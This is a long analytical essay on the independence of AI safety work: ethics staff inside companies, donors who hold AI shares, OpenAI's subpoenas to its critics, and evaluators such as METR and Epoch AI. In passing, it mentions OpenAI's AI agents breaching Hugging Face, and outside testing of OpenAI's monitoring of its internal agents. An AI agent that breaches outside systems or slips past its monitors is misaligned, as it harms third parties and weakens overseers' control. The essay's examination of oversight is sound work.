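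The interviewees mostly found product teams friendly. "Everyone's like 'Oh, I want to do this,'" said one, whom the study calls Kate. But ethics staff usually could not require changes, and senior managers seldom wanted to delay another team's launch. Teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive. This friendliness resembles the welcome that Thomson described, but nobody had to plan it, because product managers had deadlines that ethics advisers did not control.

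Companies also judged staff by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One intern, called James in the study, had to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganisations made matters worse. James had three bosses in three months, and staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them after each reorganisation.

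| What gave ethics staff leverage | What denied it to them |
|---|---|
| Allies in middle management and on product teams | Reorganisations that broke up those relationships |
| Consultation while a team was still designing a product | Consultation just before launch |
| Presenting a harm as a flaw in the product | Targets for growth and revenue, with none for ethics |
| Compulsory assessments that could send a risky product to a committee | No authority to require changes, and no budget for them |

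Compulsory assessments were rare, but the interviewees who had them mostly liked them. Many interviewees also wanted regulation, because fines would get senior managers' attention and legal standards would settle some arguments about what counts as fair.

Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product. This probably got some problems fixed, but it works only for harms that also make the product worse. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't build a profitable product at all can't present that objection as a way to improve the product, and after years of talking this way, may stop raising such objections.

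The interviews also contain evidence of fear. An ethics worker called Dave started his company's AI ethics programme but left because he expected that, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to become a whistleblower without protection. Many participants cited Gebru's departure as proof of the risk, especially for people from marginalised groups. One dismissal can therefore affect people at other companies. It may also make them less willing to threaten to leave in order to be heard, if they expect managers to act on the threat as Google did with Gebru's.

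The sample can't show how common any of this is. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Staff who had seen the most serious problems may have been the least free to talk, and satisfied staff may have had less reason to. The study also relied on participants' own accounts of their influence and didn't check them against what the companies released. Separately, the researchers asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company.

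### Cases that nobody writes up

Resignations and dismissals make good stories, while an insider who gets a dangerous feature quietly removed has little to publish and may have promised not to discuss it. Suppose 20 insiders each change a decision and 10 resign in protest. If the public hears about nine of the resignations and two of the successes, resignations make up 82% of the known cases, although successes were twice as common.

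One of these quiet successes in Garwin's career was a one-day White House workshop on airport noise, which he helped to organise in 1965. It concluded that engineers could make aircraft much quieter. Garwin believes it contributed to the remarkable improvement since then, but it is far less well known than his fight over the SST. Wiesner had told him in 1953 that one could get credit for something or get it done, but not both. Even this example depends on Garwin's own account, and aircraft might have become quieter without the workshop. Insiders who say they do more good than anyone can see may well be right, but outsiders can't verify it, and an insider who had achieved nothing could say the same.

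Many failures are just as quiet, because an official who gradually stops objecting doesn't resign, give interviews or appear in a history of dissent. The public knows how far DuBridge moved on the SST only because Representative Henry Reuss fought to get the official review released and Proxmire wrote to the review's members to ask whether they had changed their minds.

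## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research has relied on a handful of rich people, some of whom also invested in the companies the researchers study. This funding is easier to trace than the way officials gradually stop objecting, which leaves few records. American foundations have to report their grants to the tax authorities, listed companies have to describe their finances and main owners, and donors have made statements of their own.

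### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient.

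In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to be paid over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its safety work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains the grant and notes that OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left to found Anthropic with several colleagues.

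Institutions usually offer seats to their critics, but Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about AI, paid for a seat on OpenAI's board with a grant. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that this grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, which was the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI.

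Open Philanthropy's money probably mattered more to OpenAI than the $1 billion in commitments announced at its 2015 launch would suggest. OpenAI said in 2024 that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the donations. OpenAI may also have gained credibility from Open Philanthropy's support.

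The seat's effect is much harder to judge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. While he was on it, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Defenders of the grant say he encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but they concede that a single director's influence is hard to establish. By the earlier test, he certainly got a hearing, but nobody outside the boardroom can tell whether he got more than that.

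### Donors who own part of Anthropic

Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times report quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He became one of Anthropic's earliest investors and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. In early 2025, he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so they would not personally profit from selling them. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, estimates that the stake was then worth $500 million, about 3% of its estimate of his wealth. The shares were worth billions by the time Anthropic went public in November 2026.

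The transfer deals with the couple's conflict of interest better than disclosure would have. But the nonprofit can still give away more if Anthropic prospers. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so other people can't check whether it pays anyone who studies Anthropic.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is another major donor with a stake in Anthropic. He led its first big funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and had earlier invested in DeepMind, which Google later bought. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several advisers rate applications separately. He says his donations funded about $51 million of grants in 2024, not all of them for AI safety.

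Estimates of each donor's share of the field are rough. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, estimated in December 2024 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. (80,000 Hours is one of Good Ventures' larger grantees.) Longterm Wiki cites both $50 million and $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety research in 2024. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also includes work on policy and training, and counts more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025. None of these figures includes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, which the companies don't publish and which may well be larger.

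Most of this philanthropic money came from outside the companies that safety researchers usually study. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, and Tallinn made his first money from Skype. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds large AI models, so the separation is incomplete. With the Anthropic listing, far more of the money available for this research may soon come from Anthropic shares.

### Pledges and payments

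AI companies have also paid outside researchers directly, on a fairly small scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, to which charitable donors including Tallinn also contributed. That December, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for research on controlling superintelligence, with support from Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman. Anthropic has spent more on advocacy, giving $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

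The prospective sums are thousands of times larger, but little of the money has reached anyone. The table's figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), converted to Anthropic's closing price of $87.64 on 23 November 2026. The estimates for staff pledges and matching originally came from TechCrunch.

| Source | Value | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has moved the shares to a company it wholly owns, with no timetable for giving |
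| Anthropic staff | About $21 billion | Pledged, but most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of staff pledges | About $49 billion | Promised in shares |
| Anthropic's seven founders | About $118 billion | Not legally binding |

Anthropic's founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. In its filing for the listing, Anthropic described these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when to give, how much or to whom, and some of their shares may stay locked up for a year.

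Anthropic's staff scheme is firmer, and about half of employees take part. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving staff three to one, and those pledged by newer staff one to one. But donors can put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity with no deadline for spending it, so even a completed gift may take years to reach a research group.

Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026, a month before the listing, and committed 5% of its shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggested large donations to nonprofits, direct payments to groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. It said that safety research would mostly stay inside the company because the research also has commercial value. So the fund may do little for outside safety researchers, who would depend more on money from the staff and founders. Just 1% of the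 staff pledges and matching would give them about $700 million, more than three times the funding Transformer counted from Coefficient over nearly two years.

OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, is also very large on paper. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, values its 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion and notes that it can appoint the company's board. The foundation and the company are hard to separate in practice because most of the foundation's directors also sit on that board, according to Inside Philanthropy. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports early grants of $40.5 million for civic engagement and workforce development, about 0.03% of the stake's value. The head of another foundation called this "an embarrassingly small amount".

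### How dependence could work without interference

Some people in the field worry that groups funded by this wealth will lose the ability to oppose AI companies, even if no donor interferes. A group that evaluates a company's models needs to be able to conclude that the company should stop. If that conclusion would cost the group most of its income, it is already less independent, even if the company is behaving well and the researchers are honest.

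The argument relies partly on donors' sincere preferences. People who work at Anthropic tend to know each other, read the same research and take advice from the same charity specialists. Most of them presumably think Anthropic should exist, so they may give more to groups that test models, study how to make them safer or help companies write safety policies than to campaigns to shut the companies down. This is industrial selection with charitable donors in place of a corporate sponsor.

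Transformer quotes a complaint of this kind from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". (Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a model reaches its answers by examining its internal calculations.) The complaint fits the models of industrial selection well, but plenty of researchers also find the subject interesting for its own sake. Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, a rival of Anthropic.

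Donors' advisers are also close to the people they fund. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are involved in, or have close personal ties to, organisations that benefit from its grants. These ties give staff useful information and would be hard to avoid in a small field. They also make it awkward to turn down friends' projects or to fund people who think those friends are doing harm.

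A separate problem is that promised shares lose value when the share price falls. Suppose donors have promised a research group $10 million in Anthropic shares, and the group campaigns for a law that would halve the company's value. If the law passes, the group loses $5 million, and so does every other group promised the same amount. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes independent scrutiny as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Its example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to help investigate a breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. Redwood has a $36 million grant from Coefficient, but Coefficient is a foundation built mainly on Facebook money, so the grant illustrates the risk less well than future gifts of Anthropic shares would.

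Donors could largely fix this problem by selling their shares as soon as they can and investing the proceeds elsewhere. A fall in Anthropic's share price would then reduce only what they could give later. Anthropic designed its own fund to do roughly the opposite. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, its board may add another 2% of the company to the fund. If the share price rose from $83 to $124.50 and the board added the extra shares, the fund would grow from about $70 billion to $148 billion. This is generous, but it also means anyone hoping for a grant stands to gain a great deal from Anthropic's growth.

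Selling the shares would do nothing about donors' preferences, since former employees with cash may still like the same projects.

### Critics who kept their funding

One reply is that donors with shares in AI companies already fund some of those companies' harshest critics. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic from doing what it was founded to do. Two of its leaders argued for a halt in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. A few months later, Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations to MIRI. Tallinn had also signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

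This is good evidence that a large shareholder can pay for work that would cost him money. However, Tallinn helped build this field long before Anthropic existed and was worried enough to fund MIRI when hardly anyone else would. An engineer who became rich by working at Anthropic has a different history and might choose differently.

Moskovitz has also criticised the company himself. In November 2026 he told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A Coefficient grantee would therefore have little reason to fear offending him by repeating this in public. Calling for Anthropic to close would be riskier, because an investor can more easily accept a request that the whole industry slow down.

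Transformer, a publication about AI, is a smaller example. It disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder in the same article in which it criticised the field's "tight circle" of donors and printed Hendrycks's attack on grantmakers. It later investigated where Anthropic staff would send their money. But such articles threaten a funder much less than a campaign against its investments would.

Funders sometimes drop groups that publish awkward material, for reasons that are hard to assess from outside. When Good Ventures withdrew from several causes in 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure lost its largest funder. Lightcone runs LessWrong, an online forum that hosts a good deal of criticism of Anthropic. Moskovitz attributed the wider withdrawal to his limited time and the risk to his reputation, and nothing public connects it with Anthropic. Lightcone survived by raising money from Tallinn's fund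 and many individual supporters. The case shows how much a group can lose when one donor's priorities change, whatever the motive.

Another reply is that donors can't take back money they have already given. The field began to worry about this in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had financed the Future Fund, a major new source of money for AI safety, and the bankruptcy estate tried to recover some of the grants. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports the argument that nobody could claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares in this way, even if the whole industry failed. That seems right, and a group with several years' money in the bank can risk offending its donors. But a group that spends its grants as they arrive has to think about the next one, so the length of a grant may matter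 as much as its size.

Safety researchers have few other funders. Transformer notes that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research. The British government does fund it, but the partners in its Alignment Project, which began in 2025 with £15 million, include Anthropic and Amazon. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including the MacArthur Foundation, pledged $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, but most of that work is not about catastrophic risk. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

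A group with no other funding may have to close if it refuses money made from AI, and a critic who can't pay for computers or lawyers doesn't have much influence either. But the shortage of other donors also makes it riskier to offend the ones who remain. This shortage is an equally good reason for struggling groups to accept the money and for governments and other foundations to offer some of their own.

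Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, seems to accept the general worry. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he says of companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new giving. If Coefficient distributes much of Anthropic's wealth, its staff will need to fund people who want to restrain the company that made their donors rich.

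Researchers could test the structural argument over the next few years. If it is right, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than groups whose work helps the companies make and keep voluntary promises. Slower growth alone wouldn't prove that AI money was responsible, since donors might find the first groups less persuasive. The evidence would be stronger if those groups had much less success with donors who hold AI shares than with donors who don't.

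### What policy experts said about industry influence

Companies may also affect research to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how this happens in the United States. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a charitable foundation. Four were based in Europe or Britain, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The lead researcher showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

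| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and panels | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, posts and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
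| Media capture | Influencing what journalists report | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about the companies' influence. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or never be adopted. Only three discussed the opposite theory, popular among some investors, that large companies want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals.

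A former congressional staffer said that companies support "people who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs", which is a case of industrial selection. Companies might do this with advisory seats, professorships or money to free academics from teaching. The staffer also said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more information than their opponents. A safety researcher who joins such an argument may improve a rule but also help keep broader questions, such as whether to build the system at all, off the agenda.

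The counts show how often well-placed people thought a channel was important, not how much it changed any law. The researchers chose interviewees partly for convenience, and giving them a list probably led them to mention some channels they would otherwise have left out. The list also had no separate entry for donors who own shares in AI companies. The lead researcher was a fellow at RAND, a research institute that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That funding doesn't discredit the findings, but it shows how hard it is to study influence in this field from entirely outside it. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for AI research and policy work, which the Anthropic listing has made more urgent and harder to arrange.

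### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Institutions can also pressure critics instead of courting them. In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. Many had objected to its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was suing to block the plan.

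Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena at home one evening in August. The subpoena covered his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, a California bill that required large AI companies to publish their safety plans. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted records of everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices. He later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

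Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the lawsuit. He said this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether it was coordinating with Musk, and that such requests were a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both said they had received no money from Musk.

OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding its critics. He had donated $10 million to another of the seven, the Future of Life Institute, in 2015, and a rival who secretly paid seemingly independent critics would be doing what tobacco companies once did. But OpenAI didn't need a group's correspondence about a state law, or a list of the reporters it had spoken to, to find out about Musk's money. Lawyers often begin with broad demands and expect to negotiate. Large companies are used to this, but it is frightening for a group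 with a handful of staff. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Calvin and Johnston kept speaking out after the subpoenas, which brought their groups far more attention than usual. The governor of California signed SB 53 that September. Nobody can tell how many smaller groups decided to write about something else after reading about Johnston's trouble with insurers.

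The San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead local opposition to OpenAI's restructuring, also received a subpoena. In November 2026, Anthropic pledged $50 million to a fund at the foundation for Bay Area nonprofits. According to Canelakes, the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a shelter, a charity for the poor and a firefighters' toy programme. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was rewarding the foundation for opposing a rival. But if Anthropic ever proposes its own restructuring, the foundation will have to decide whether to oppose a company that pays for some of its charitable work.

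## Outside evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

Outside evaluators examine an AI company's models and safety practices without working for the company. They can turn down the company's money, but unlike a charity that does so, they can't do most of their job unless the company gives them access.

Outside evaluators can test a released model without permission. But to find out whether safeguards work, they may also need unreleased models, model weights, training records, logs of what AI agents did inside the company, and time with the staff who built the systems. Companies have reasons to guard all this, since rivals could copy it and criminals could misuse some of it. The companies therefore decide whether such an evaluation happens and what the evaluators see, and they often want a say in what the public reads afterwards.

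### METR's money and friendships

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Most of its income is donations from foundations and individuals, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the roughly six months to August 2026, so METR could lose a company's goodwill without running short of money.

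These rules leave some gaps. METR accepts many free tokens, the units of text that companies use to measure and charge for the use of their models. It also accepts money from people with a stake in AI companies, including grants recommended by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund. A ban on gifts from a company's staff doesn't cover its shareholders, who may have more to lose from a critical evaluation than most employees.

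METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has written that companies' safety arguments are becoming more complex and depend on details of how they train their models. The researchers best able to examine these companies are often people the companies would like to employ, so METR has to compete with them on pay to hire those researchers.

Evaluators may also be friends with staff at the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some company staff. Gyges argues that accounting rules would treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest, and that METR would probably have to withdraw under such rules. The standard is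 reasonable, but AI safety has far fewer qualified people than accounting, so adopting it strictly might leave few experienced evaluators.

METR also has an intellectual stake. It prototyped the kind of safety policy that many AI companies have since adopted, in which a company plans to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. METR may want this approach to succeed, which could make it lenient towards companies that adopt such policies or strict with those that don't follow them.

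### Who may change a review

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found that Anthropic's February report didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used the model. The survey was too small and imprecise to show much, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

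METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both versions so readers could see how its assessment had changed after the company responded, and it recommended the original. By contrast, outsiders could not compare drafts of the sudden infant death review that Philip Morris commissioned until litigation made them public.

For another review, published on 20 October, Anthropic had the right to redact any part or veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that the company removed nothing and that they made only minor changes in response to its comments and did not change their conclusions.

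That is reassuring about this review. But if a company vetoed a harsh review, readers might never learn that it existed. The published reviews would then look more favourable than the full set, as published drug trials did in Oostrom's study. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and METR expected different terms for its later work.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun with METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received workspace and company equipment.

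The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. The team took no payment and held about fifteen interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what else Anthropic showed them, which included measures of progress in different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models,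 and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence was an Anthropic index based on benchmark scores.

| Rate of improvement since October 2025 (earlier rate = 1) | Estimate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
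| Growth in Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in the index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Growth in the index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and stressed how uncertain this was. With only the index, a reader could reasonably believe that the pace of progress had barely increased or that it had nearly tripled. Confidence in a figure near two has to come partly from evidence that METR saw and the public didn't.

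Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since faster rivals might be more dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more.

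METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. This is a serious limitation by the standard that Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, had set out six weeks earlier in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should see enough evidence to form their own views, rather than having to trust evaluators' scientific judgement too. Other scientists could have helped most with the ambiguous evidence, much of which Anthropic withheld from them.

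METR also criticised Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

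The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters, but the public wording sounded much more certain than the private wording. An outsider without access could not have discovered this discrepancy, and an employee might not have been free to publish it.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR may have had some influence, judging by the timing, but Anthropic had all the underlying data and might have said the same thing without METR.

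### How independent was the assessment?

The headline finding is weak evidence that METR can state conclusions Anthropic dislikes. Amodei had already argued publicly that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and had called on the industry to slow down. The finding also came less than three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and investors may have been pleased to hear that its models were improving so quickly.

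METR's less flattering disclosures are better evidence. It told readers how much Anthropic had redacted and criticised the company's risk report. It also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

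METR's dependence on Anthropic for access still limited what it could investigate. The original plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR could report this, but it couldn't insist on seeing the figures, which would have helped show how far the company's spending matched its stated concern for safety.

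Before the assessment came out, Gyges argued that METR was no meaningful check on Anthropic because it had too few staff, wasn't independent enough and held no authority that the company couldn't revoke. The November criticism answers part of the charge about independence, but the charge about authority still stands. METR has previously said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. Like a well-informed reporter, it can embarrass a company, but it can't delay a release or impose a fine.

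Other companies have allowed criticism too. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and published critical findings in October 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

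All these reviews took place at companies that agreed to them. A company with more to hide could refuse, so the published record may make the industry look more open than it is. A company could also agree to a review and then mislead its reviewers. After reviewing a pilot risk report for Anthropic in 2025, METR admitted that its methods would not be robust if a developer tried to game them.

### FrontierMath

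METR told its readers that evidence was missing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier signed a contract that prevented it from being as open. In November 2024, Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems for testing AI models. It kept the problems unpublished, and news coverage explained that this would stop AI companies from training on them.

Leading models solved less than 2% of the benchmark's problems. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%. As Fortune (2025) reported the following month, OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions.

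More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder, citing a critic's online post, reports that they didn't know about OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. This account doesn't come from a survey of the mathematicians, but Epoch accepted that it should have been more open with them.

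On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called bruce notes that Epoch added a line to its paper on 20 December thanking OpenAI for its support. The line didn't mention OpenAI's access to the problems. In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors hadn't been told about OpenAI's involvement. In the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He explained that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3.

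Besiroglu also said that Epoch could check OpenAI's scores with a separate set of problems that the company couldn't see. The project's lead then pointed out that this set didn't exist yet. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems it could see.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems or that o3's score was inflated. But many people took the score as the result of an independent test, when OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The mathematicians also lost the chance to refuse or ask for different terms, though some might have been happy to work for OpenAI.

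Epoch AI responded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* by promising to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose these arrangements publicly. It didn't give up company money, since OpenAI had already commissioned a further set of harder problems. Epoch AI now publishes a list of donations of $70,000 or more, which includes at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025. An evaluator that relies less on companies may therefore come to rely heavily on one foundation.

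The two cases involve different kinds of dependence. Epoch took OpenAI's money for a test it could have run without inside information about the company. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it needs Anthropic's data to assess the company's internal research. A rule against company funding would have prevented the FrontierMath affair but would do little about the redactions in METR's assessment.

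### Ways to make evaluators more independent

| Remedy | Use by December 2026 | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties and redactions | METR and Epoch AI | Whether to grant access, and on what terms |
| Right to publish | METR, subject to redaction | Which evidence readers see |
| Payment by donors, a pool or the public | METR, through donors and public bodies | Access |
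| Assignment by a third party | No known case at a frontier AI company | How fully its staff cooperate |
| Embedded evaluators | METR at Anthropic | Redactions, and how long the arrangement lasts |
| Legal right of access | European Union | How fully its staff cooperate |

Disclosure takes little effort and would have prevented much of the trouble over FrontierMath. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tried to set out its practices in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). But readers often don't know how far to discount a conflicted adviser, as the coin-jar experiments showed. Specific disclosures, such as that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, are more useful to readers than general statements about social ties, though they don't restore the evidence.

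A right to publish everything would bring it back, but companies would probably respond by showing evaluators less. Publishing some details could also help criminals or, as Anthropic fears, speed up rivals. One compromise would be to let someone other than the company decide which redactions are necessary. Another would be to show officials the full version. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should read METR's complete assessment, and endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. With enough technical help, officials could then judge whether the company had hidden trade secrets or embarrassments, but they would have to avoid leaking the contents.

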